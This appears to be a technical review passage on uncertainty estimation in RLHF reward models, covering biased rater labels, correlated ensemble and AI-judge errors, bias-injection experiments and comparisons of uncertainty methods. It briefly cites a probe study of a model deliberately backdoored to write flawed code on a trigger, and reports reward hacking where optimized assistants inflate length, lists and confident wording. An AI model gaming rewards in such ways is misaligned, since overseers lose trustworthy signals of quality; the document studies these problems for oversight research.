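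The same paper also suggests that a method that detects artificial failures may miss natural ones. It tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, could detect wrong programs. A similar probe had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The paper's own probe did little better than chance on wrong programs produced by ordinary RLHF. An uncertainty signal that detects the effects of a missing document could likewise fail to detect the effects of real ignorance. Testing several handicaps, and including at least one group of raters who lack expertise, would give some protection against this.

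A related problem is that a reward model may copy more mistakes from people than from a small model, so uncertainty estimates that look good with a small model as the rater could look worse with human raters. Large language models learn from human text, so they should be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but they have no such practice in imitating a smaller model. In the *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, and preliminary tests suggested that students generalize better when the mistakes are hard to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests checking its results with third-grade children as the supervisors.

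### When the language model already knows the answer

The other main objection, which also applies to expert relabeling, is that the reward model's uncertainty may come from pretraining. If the model is uncertain about labels from handicapped raters because they contradict text it was trained on, that uncertainty could disappear on questions nobody has answered, where developers most need it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises this objection against its own results and offers a partial reply from computer vision. AlexNet, an early image classifier, supplied labels for training much stronger models that had been pretrained on unlabeled images. These models still did considerably better than AlexNet. A model can therefore surpass a weak supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, at least in accuracy and on images.

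In the two-model comparison, the experimenter can measure how much of a pass depends on answers the starting language model had already stored. Before any reward training, that model answers the 300 questions on which the handicap changed the label, each in several wordings to expose lucky guesses. Suppose it reliably answers 180 of them correctly. In outcome B, the extra rise in uncertainty averaged 0.12. If the rise is 0.20 on those 180 questions and zero on the other 120, the average is still 0.12, but the signal detects only mistakes that the language model could already have corrected. If the rise is 0.12 on both groups, the reward model has somehow become less certain of wrong labels on questions it could not have reliably answered beforehand, which would be much better evidence of competence beyond the raters.

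Using questions newer than the training data prevents leaks in tests with checkable answers, but the model can still use general knowledge of the subject. For example, a new passage about an invented company tests reading, which pretraining teaches well, and a new medical question tests facts that have been in textbooks for decades.

A failure is more serious on questions the starting model could already answer correctly. If the handicap clearly changed the labels on those questions and the reward model is still confident in the raters' mistake, then training has overridden the correct answer without the reward model's uncertainty reflecting it. That uncertainty is unlikely to be a better signal on questions where the starting model lacked the relevant information.

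## Testing for confident errors from biased labels

A reward model can be confident in its raters' mistakes even when training works as intended. If most raters make the same mistake on one kind of question, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts that mistake, and more labels make the prediction more precise. An experimenter can measure how badly this affects an uncertainty signal by adding a known bias to correct labels and making it progressively stronger.

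### Why more labels make the error look more certain

Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs like the one about emphysema and choose the smooth, wrong answer over the terse, correct one 70% of the time. If the model gives the smooth answer a probability of p, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. If 95% of physicians would choose the terse answer, a reward model that matched them would give the smooth answer a probability of 0.05, and its loss would be 2.11. Training therefore moves a model away from the physicians' view even if it started there.

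As calculated earlier, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. With n labels, the standard error of that gap is

1 / √(n × 0.7 × 0.3).

With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.022, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the reward gap. With 100 labels, the interval would run from 0.42 to 1.27. Collecting a hundred times as many labels makes the interval a tenth as wide but leaves it centered on the raters' preference. The physicians' preference corresponds to a gap of −2.94, which has the opposite sign.

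Ensemble disagreement shrinks in the same way. If five reward models each learned from a separate sample of 10,000 such labels, their gaps would typically differ by a few hundredths, and all five would favor the smooth answer. A developer who uses the spread to measure epistemic uncertainty would conclude that the models had almost nothing left to learn.

The score margin does not reveal the mistake either. If raters choose the right answer 70% of the time on another type of comparison, the model will learn the same gap of 0.85, with the same interval. Nothing in the labels distinguishes comparisons where most raters are right from those where most are wrong.

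The interval is too narrow if raters who work under the same conditions make correlated errors. To correct for this, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, which divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With one label per rater, groups of 200 and a hypothetical correlation of 0.1, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. The interval widens to between 0.65 and 1.04, which still excludes zero.

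Optimization can then magnify a small bias. If a language model maximizes reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting model, a shift of Δr in the score gap between two answers multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ). When λ is 0.1, a shift of 0.12 multiplies the favored answer's odds against the other by 3.3. An uncertainty penalty would not prevent this if the reward model's uncertainty were the same for both answers.

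### How random errors differ

Random mistakes in the labels show up as lower confidence in the model. Suppose raters get 30% of labels wrong in each of two datasets. In the first, the mistakes fall at random, and a model that fits the labels gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every comparison, so it always chooses correctly. In the second, every rater is wrong on the same 30% of comparisons and right on the rest. A model that learns this pattern is wrong on 30% of comparisons and almost certain about all of them.

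The labels are 70% accurate in both datasets, so a developer cannot tell from overall accuracy which kind of error they contain. Random flips that affect fewer than half of the labels move the fitted probability toward 0.5 without reversing the model's choice. A shared bias can reverse the choice and then, as more raters adopt it, move the probability away from 0.5 again.

### Ensembles whose members share an error

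Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they omit bias. A model's expected loss consists of noise in the data, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many training runs. Variance, the only part that ensemble disagreement estimates, is the spread of individual predictions around that average.

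Their demonstration uses a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization, which discourages complicated fits, kept an ensemble of small neural networks from following the oscillations. The networks were all wrong there in much the same way, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The error instead inflated the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

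The ensemble also missed part of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 new datasets, with ten random starts for each, to measure how much predictions varied. The ensemble's spread reflected only the variation between random starts, because all its members were trained on the same dataset.

Bias in the raters' labels is harder to detect than the bias in this demonstration, where the networks failed to fit their data and the leftover error raised the noise estimate. A reward model that fits biased labels leaves no such error. If 98% of raters choose the wrong answer, the model's estimates of both kinds of uncertainty can be low. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, though only expert knowledge would help when the raters are biased.

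*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the problem does not depend on how the ensemble was built. Each member's score can be written as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the true quality of some answers were higher by any amount, and every member's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. So no calculation that uses only the scores, including a measure of their disagreement, can tell the two cases apart.

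Suppose each of the five reward models in an ensemble has an error variance of 1.1. If 1.0 of that variance comes from an error all five share and the rest is independent, their average score has an error variance of 1.02, and their expected disagreement (the average squared distance from the mean score) is 0.08. If all the errors are independent, the error variance is 0.22 and the expected disagreement is 0.88. The ensemble with the shared error therefore has one eleventh of the disagreement but nearly five times the error variance.

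Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into five reward models with different random seeds. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members shared it. With the largest models, best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries beat the starting language model 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% with a single reward model. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these figures may be too favorable.

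Even the ensembles with different pretraining shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one of them, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Only some of these errors can be traced to the raters. People preferred slightly longer summaries, and optimization exaggerated that preference. But lists were about as common in the assistant answers people preferred as in those they rejected, so the labels show no obvious preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moved outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. A test for rater bias has to rule out this second cause, which requires knowing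 what bias the labels contain.

### Biases shared across AI judges

Adding judges from different model families helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then n judges provide the evidence of

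n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.34 would be worth fewer than three independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Two of its judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

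Repeated approval of a label has the same weakness. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and a judge approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. One approval raises the chance to 88%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 95%. If the second judge has the same bias and approves whatever the first one approved, the chance stays at 88%. *JABER* (2026) accounts for this in quality control by jointly estimating whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

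Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used AI judges' scores to train a language model on medical questions. They gave more weight to confident judges and discarded outputs on which two judges strongly disagreed. The model scored 0.364 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.339 for one trained with the best single judge. Disagreement was useful for removing unreliable scores.

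However, the lengths of the answers suggest a bias that this filter would miss. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training with any one of four judges raised the average to between 3,016 and 4,742. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, though the higher score may be because the test cut long answers short. Two judges that both favor length will agree in preferring an answer that is too long. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not eliminate shared biases, and that discarding disagreements may remove cases in which only one judge detected a safety problem.

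### Confident wording and the model's own confidence

A reward model can favor confident wording without being overconfident in its own judgments. Favoring confident wording is a fault in the scores it gives answers, while overconfidence is a fault in its uncertainty signal. The model could score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one and still assign high uncertainty to that ranking.

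*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for the first fault. It compared answers written as direct statements with the same answers written after a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When an answer was wrong, all five models significantly preferred the direct version. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

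The experiment does not show whether the preference came from the raters, since a reward model can also acquire preferences from pretraining. It also did not test whether score margins or ensemble disagreement could flag the mistake. An experimenter could test this on the questions where hedging the correct answer made the reward model switch to the wrong one. The facts in both answers are unchanged, so the wording causes the error. If measured uncertainty is as low after the switch as it is on ordinary correct choices, these are confident errors.

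### Adding a known bias to clean labels

To test for errors that come from biased labels, the experimenter has to control the bias. *ABC-Align* (2026) does this in a purely numerical simulation. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased teacher adds μ times a random direction to the weights. A larger μ makes more of the teacher's labels wrong. If the added vector is perpendicular to the true weights and equal in length, the teacher mislabels a quarter of comparisons. Errors can be measured exactly in the simulation, but it cannot show how a language model's existing knowledge interacts with the bias.

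A version for real reward models, here with a bias toward long answers, would have six steps:

1. Build pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer with the help of a checker. Make the incorrect answer longer in 30% of pairs, the correct answer longer in another 30%, and the lengths equal in the rest.
2. Choose a bias strength s between 0 and 1. Where the lengths differ, replace the correct label with a vote for the longer answer with probability s.
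3. As a control, take the clean labels again and flip the same overall share of them, 0.3s, at random.
4. Train one ensemble on the biased labels and another on the control labels, from the same starting models.
5. On new pairs, compare each ensemble's choices and uncertainty with the checker's verdicts.
6. Repeat at several strengths, and plot accuracy, uncertainty and confident errors against s.

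The longer answer is correct as often as it is wrong, so length does not predict the clean labels. To test for a bias toward assertiveness, the experimenter would vary the hedging and keep the lengths equal.

The table shows what would happen if each model fitted the label probabilities exactly. Uncertainty is again one minus the probability of the chosen answer, and an error counts as confident if its uncertainty is at most 0.25.

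| Bias strength s | Wrong labels | Accuracy, biased labels | Mean uncertainty, biased labels | Confident errors, biased labels | Accuracy, random errors | Mean uncertainty, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 100% | 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 70% | 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 0.18 |
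| 0.8 | 24% | 70% | 0.06 | 30% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 70% | 0.00 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |

Up to a strength of 0.4, models trained on biased labels and on labels with random errors have the same accuracy and mean uncertainty. Past 0.5, the model trained on biased labels chooses the longer answer even when that answer is wrong. As the bias strengthens further, this model's uncertainty falls back to zero while its accuracy stays at 70%. The model trained on labels with random errors becomes steadily more uncertain and makes no confident errors at any strength shown.

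Testing only at a strength of 0.6 would give a misleadingly good result. The raters there are split on pairs where the longer answer is wrong and unanimous on the others, so the score margin separates the model's errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. AUROC is still 1 at a strength of 0.8, but the errors no longer trigger a warning. At 1.0, the raters are unanimous on every pair, and AUROC drops to 0.5.

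Real curves will be smoother, because models don't fit their labels exactly. The experimenter should plot ensemble disagreement as a separate line, since the calculation behind the table predicts that it will stay near zero throughout. If disagreement rises on the biased pairs but not in the control, it reflects something that the label probabilities don't contain.

The experiment needs a run with s at 0 because reward models may favor or penalize length before anyone adds a bias. On grade-school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared short correct answers, averaging 171 words, with versions lengthened to 477. An older reward model favored the long versions, but several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. Repeating the experiment with a bias toward short answers would show whether a result depends on the direction of the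 bias.

Length may also be too easy a case. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. This did not work well for a bias toward agreeing with the user, which was mixed up with useful information. A layperson's misconception about medicine is probably more like the bias toward agreement than the bias about length. The experimenter should therefore include at least one bias that depends on what the answers mean, such as a preference for a common misconception about one disease.

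### When pretraining conflicts with the labels

The main objection to the derivation is that it ignores what the reward model learned in pretraining. If some ensemble members follow the labels and others follow what they learned earlier, they will disagree strongly on exactly the comparisons the raters got wrong.

This could happen, but probably only over a limited range of bias. If a share k of the ensemble's members follows the labels, the variance in their choices is k(1 − k), which peaks when the members are evenly split. Nearly all members would still choose the correct answer if the bias were weak, and nearly all would choose the raters' answer if it were strong, so the ensemble would agree in both cases. More training on the same labels would also tend to move the remaining members toward the raters' answer.

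One result from Fein and colleagues suggests that reward models do retain relevant knowledge. After they removed the direction for hedging, every model scored direct wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording higher where it ranked them incorrectly. The models' original preference for direct wording had apparently hidden information about their accuracy. But the researchers had to identify and remove that preference first, so the result does not show that members of an ordinary ensemble disagree when their knowledge conflicts with the labels.

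Removing the preference can also do harm. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the statement each reward model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. Fully removing the relevant directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it for two others, from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13.

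In another experiment, they selected questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five models then preferred the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a possible counterexample from short-video ranking. It measured bias in satisfaction labels against users' questionnaire answers and found that the model's learned uncertainty rose steadily across five groups of video pairs, from very low bias to very high. However, it measured bias as the distance between the questionnaire answer and the average of several labels. When those labels disagree, their average lies between the two possible answers and the measured bias is moderate, so a model could produce part of this trend by learning where labels disagree. A stronger test would use only pairs on which all the labels agreed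 and the questionnaire contradicted them.

The bias-injection experiment could test the objection directly by including two subjects, one that the starting models know well and one that the experimenter has invented. A fictional handbook that the models have never seen could determine the correct answers in the invented subject. The bias and the number of labels would be the same in both subjects. If knowledge from pretraining causes the disagreement, ensemble spread on the raters' mistakes should rise much more in the familiar subject, and the dissenting members should tend to choose the correct answer. If spread rises equally in both, the disagreement has another cause, perhaps how hard the bias is to learn.

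The experimenter should vary the number of labels as well as the strength of the bias. An increase in spread that appears with 1,000 biased labels but disappears with 10,000 would be of little use to a developer with a large dataset.

### Ways to expose a shared bias

The cheapest check is to compare scores for pairs of answers that differ only in a suspected feature, because it needs no expert. If two answers have the same content but one is longer or more assertive, a large and consistent score gap indicates a bias toward that feature. The method finds only biases that someone has thought to look for. It also works poorly for errors caused by raters' missing knowledge, because an experimenter cannot change a false medical claim into a true one while keeping the content the same.

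Comparing reward models with different pretraining can reveal errors that come from how one model extrapolates. It is less useful for detecting bias in the labels, because every model that fits the 10,000 labels in the example will produce a gap near 0.85. A model that never trained on those labels is a better comparison, though it may have learned the same misconception from other human text.

Differently informed raters address the problem most directly, and only a few may be needed. Suppose 70% of laypeople chose the smooth answer on one type of comparison, but only two of ten physicians do. If physicians shared the lay preference, two or fewer would choose that answer about 0.2% of the time. The ten physician labels would be strong evidence of an error that 10,000 lay labels could not reveal. As in any expert relabeling, the sample has to include comparisons on which the model is confident.

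The better-informed labels can contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a reference score can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble, because it changes every member's measured error by the same amount. The experimenter can solve this by using two references with independent errors, measuring the ensemble's errors against each, and computing the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The references' errors cancel out on average in this covariance.

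Independent references are easiest to find for tasks whose answers can be checked. Afrin and Shihab used two AI models from different families as references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the verdict on the ensemble would have depended on which model was treated as the truth.

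## Comparing uncertainty methods against each other

An experimenter with reference labels can score several uncertainty methods on the same comparisons. The methods differ in what can affect their uncertainty, so it helps to know how each one calculates it before reading the results. One common version of the Bayesian method, for example, computes uncertainty without using the raters' choices.

### How each method computes its number

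Most of these methods start from an embedding z, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and answer at a language model's last layer. From z they compute a score r and an uncertainty u.

The **score margin** is the natural baseline because every reward model supplies it for free. For two answers with scores r and r′, the uncertainty is

1 − σ(|r − r′|),

which is the probability the model gives to the answer it did not choose. A more expensive method is worth using only if it beats this.

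An **ensemble of output heads** puts K small networks on top of one frozen language model. Each head starts from different random weights and produces its own score r_k. The mean is the ensemble's score and the standard deviation is its uncertainty:

r = (1/K) Σ r_k

u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ).

*RewardUQ* also penalizes heads for moving away from their starting weights, which keeps them different from one another. But every head takes the same z as input, so no head can use information that z lacks.

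An **ensemble of LoRA adapters** varies the language model too. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 weights to learn instead of 16.8 million. Each ensemble member has its own output head and its own corrections throughout the model, so the members' embeddings differ. The formulas for r and u stay the same.

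**Monte Carlo dropout** gets many scores from one model by switching off a random selection of the entries in z, scoring the answer, and repeating with a new selection. *RewardUQ* applies it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With dropout pattern m, the score implied by the trained model π is

r_m = λ ln( π(y | x; m) / π₀(y | x) ) + C(x),

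where π₀ is the model before training, λ is a constant and C(x) depends only on the prompt. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of r_m over the patterns. Because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, this spread may grow with length even if the quality of the answer doesn't change.

A **Bayesian linear head** scores an answer as θᵀz. Applying the Laplace approximation introduced earlier to the weights θ gives

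u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ w_i d_i d_iᵀ.

Here d_i is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in training comparison i, and w_i is p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the fitted probability. Uncertainty is low in directions where many training pairs differed.

*RewardUQ* sets every w_i to 1 to keep the calculation practical. Reversing a rater's choice changes the sign of d_i but leaves d_i d_iᵀ the same, so with these equal weights, a frozen language model and a fixed λ, u depends on which texts were compared and not on which answers won. A model trained on physicians' choices would have the same u as one trained on laypeople's choices for the same pairs, and their confidence could differ only because their scores differ.

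**Mean-variance prediction** outputs a mean r and a variance s² for each answer. The predicted preference probability is approximately

σ( (r − r′) / √(1 + 0.39(s² + s′²)) ).

A score gap of 2 with a total variance of 4 gives a preference probability of 0.78, and so does a gap of 1.25 with no variance. One comparison can't distinguish these cases, so the model has to learn the variance from patterns across many comparisons. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric uncertainty and does not test the method.

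### Why scores need centering

Suppose three heads score two answers to the same prompt:

| Head | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B | A after centering | B after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every head scores A exactly 1 point above B, but the standard deviation of each answer's raw scores is 4. With β = 2, the intervals are 1 ± 8 for A and 0 ± 8 for B. They overlap, so the judgment counts as unconfident. The whole spread comes from the per-prompt constants described earlier, and subtracting each head's average score for the prompt removes it.

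*RewardUQ* centers scores during training with a penalty proportional to (r_k(A) + r_k(B))², an idea it credits to Eisenstein and colleagues. It calls this step crucial, but the best settings for the head ensemble omitted the centering penalty for three of the ten base models. Those three settings all used the penalty for moving away from the starting weights, which may also have limited the offsets.

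The Bayesian head has a similar problem. H contains only differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding comparisons provides no information about a component of z that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If λ is 0.01, such a component with length 0.1 gives each answer an uncertainty of 0.1/√0.01, or 1. The component cancels when the experimenter computes u from the difference z − z′ instead of z.

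The overlap test effectively adds the uncertainties of the two centered answers. For an ensemble, the spread of the score differences is also a better measure than this sum, because the heads' errors on the two answers may partly cancel.

Arbitrary offsets in reward-model scores make some published examples of disagreement hard to interpret. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation could be real disagreement and some could be arbitrary offsets, but scores for a single answer are not enough to tell them apart.

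### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods: 20 output heads, 8 LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 patterns, and the Bayesian head. It builds them on two families of language models. The Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general-purpose. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout tests stop at 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computing power.

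The researchers chose settings using UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. Among the settings with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.05 and an expected bound calibration error (EBCE) of at most 0.01, they picked those with the highest ranking score (RS). They also trained the methods on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs and the Tulu 3 mixture of 273,000, and tested everything on RewardBench.

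The Bayesian head had the highest RS in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble, which leave the language model frozen, did much better when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adapt the language model itself.

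Gains in RS shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell, but more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. For example, if a model's error rate drops from 20% to 10% while its confident-false rate drops from 4% to 3%, the share of its errors that are confident rises from 20% to 30%. The calibration plots, which compare models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, complicate this explanation because the smaller model was slightly overconfident when it made a confident prediction.

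The published calibration figures also differ. The paper's main text gives an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.01, but only for those two Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback. The appendix is the safest source and covers every configuration. There, ECE is typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but EBCE rises sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The *RewardUQ* project page gives 0.10 and 0.04 as upper limits for all methods across configurations, omitting both "typically" and the exception. Even an ECE of 0.10 is twice the limit used to choose the settings, so calibration on UltraFeedback did not always carry over to RewardBench.

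Although the methods share the same data, the comparison between them is uneven. The search covered 27 combinations of settings each for the head ensemble and dropout, but only nine each for LoRA and the Bayesian head. The interval constant β was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. RS measures each method at a single threshold, so different values of β could change the ranking. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether the small gaps between methods are larger than the variation between seeds.

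### How much better informed the test labels are

The training labels came largely from AI. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and AI judges supplied many of the preferences in the other two datasets. A test of competence beyond these raters needs reference labels that are right where the raters were wrong.

RewardBench meets this need better in some categories than in others. Its reasoning category pairs correct solutions or programs with faulty ones, and an AI judge can miss the fault. Many of its chat pairs contain one answer from a strong language model and one from a much weaker model, and an AI judge can usually tell them apart. Labels in the safety category partly reflect a policy about which requests a model should refuse, so a rater who disagrees with them may simply have a different standard.

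*RewardUQ* reports results averaged over these categories and has no labels from the original AI raters on the RewardBench pairs, so it can't show which errors the reward models learned from their raters. This would be easy to fix if the model that rated the training answers is still available. That model could judge all 2,985 RewardBench pairs without seeing the benchmark's labels. If it were wrong on 10%, the experimenter would have about 300 rater errors to study.

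People with search engines and other tools checked some of the 26 million comparisons used to train the Skywork starting models. A Skywork model trained further on UltraFeedback may therefore detect mistakes in UltraFeedback because it learned from better-informed labels earlier. That helps a developer who wants an accurate reward model, but it breaks the rule that the training labels must come from raters who lacked the truth. The results from general-purpose Qwen3 models are closer to a fair test of whether a reward model can exceed its raters' competence, though these models may have learned some of the answers in pretraining.

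### Error on the most confident half

Pan and colleagues compared more methods than *RewardUQ* did, but on numerical ratings instead of paired comparisons. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating. It uses the median as the score and the width of the range between a low and a high quantile as the uncertainty. It then adjusts the range to contain about 90% of the ratings in a fifth of the training data held out for this purpose.

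The table shows mean squared error on the half of the test items with the lowest uncertainty. The best rival is a different method on each dataset.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best rival | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

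UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but its developers ran the comparison. It beat the next-best method by 2% on HelpSteer and 5% on UltraFeedback, with no error bars reported. Its much larger gain on PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to dismiss. The results table also omits three methods that the paper lists as baselines.

These figures combine two abilities, predicting ratings accurately and identifying which predictions to trust. Suppose one method has a squared error of 0.50 on every item, so selecting items by its uncertainty can't lower the error. Another has an average error of 0.80, but its uncertainty identifies a half of the items with an average error of 0.55. The first method scores better in this kind of table, although only the second has useful uncertainty. Reporting each method's error on all items as well would show how much selecting by uncertainty lowers it.

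UARM also mathematically guarantees that its intervals contain a chosen share of future ratings. The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the calibration items, and Pan and colleagues warn that optimizing a language model may break this condition. A more basic limit is that the intervals cover what the raters would say, and raters can be wrong. If laypeople overrate a dangerous medical answer, a narrow interval around their rating still satisfies the guarantee.

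### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested uncertainty in use. They trained a small model on 6,766 human-labeled comparisons and sent its most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The small model reads both answers at once and predicts their score difference, so it has no per-prompt offset to center. Its uncertainty grows with the distance between a new pair and the training pairs:

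u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a transformed embedding of the pair and Σ is a covariance matrix computed from the training data.

The control sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement the uncertainty signal achieved, where 100% would match sending every pair.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Share of possible gain |
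|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 38% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 86% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 18% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 69% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, but judging them still gave higher accuracy than judging random pairs for the same amount of time. On RewardBench, at about 540 seconds, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones.

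This is good evidence that the signal finds errors a stronger judge can correct, but weaker evidence about errors that come from a bias. In RM-Bench's hard subset, the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the small model chose correctly on only 44.9% of pairs. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty achieved 60% of the possible gain on the hard subset, compared with 94% on the easy one. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a router that sends fewer than half the pairs may not reach all the errors when the model is wrong on more than half. In RewardBench's safety category, random routing did better than uncertainty routing at the highest number of judge calls, with 91.6% accuracy against 90.0%.

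Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a language model. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, was 29.8% when those pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. Without the judge, it was 28.1%. The paper reports one result for each setting, so differences this small could be noise.

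The most important missing control is routing by score margin. Random routing is easy to beat, and sending the pairs with the smallest margins to the stronger judge would have required nothing extra. Xu and colleagues argue that small margins often indicate ties, which no judge can settle, while distance from the training data indicates missing knowledge that a stronger judge might have. The argument is plausible, but they don't test it in their tables.

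### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start every method from the same language model and train it on the same comparisons, using rater labels only.
2. Give each method the same number of tuning trials and report its computing cost.
3. Tune on rater labels from separate comparisons, and fix every setting before looking at the reference labels.
4. Train each method at least five times with new seeds. For an ensemble, this means at least five complete ensembles.
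5. Include the score margin and answer length as baselines.
6. Compare methods at the same coverage, adjusting β for each so that the same share of pairs counts as confident.
7. Use a paired bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in each difference between methods.
8. Report results separately for comparisons the raters got right and comparisons they got wrong.

Comparing the methods at equal compute matters because they use such different amounts. Twenty heads can share one pass through the language model, while eight LoRA adapters require eight passes for every answer. The compute for those eight passes might instead be used for one larger reward model, whose score margin could be the better signal.

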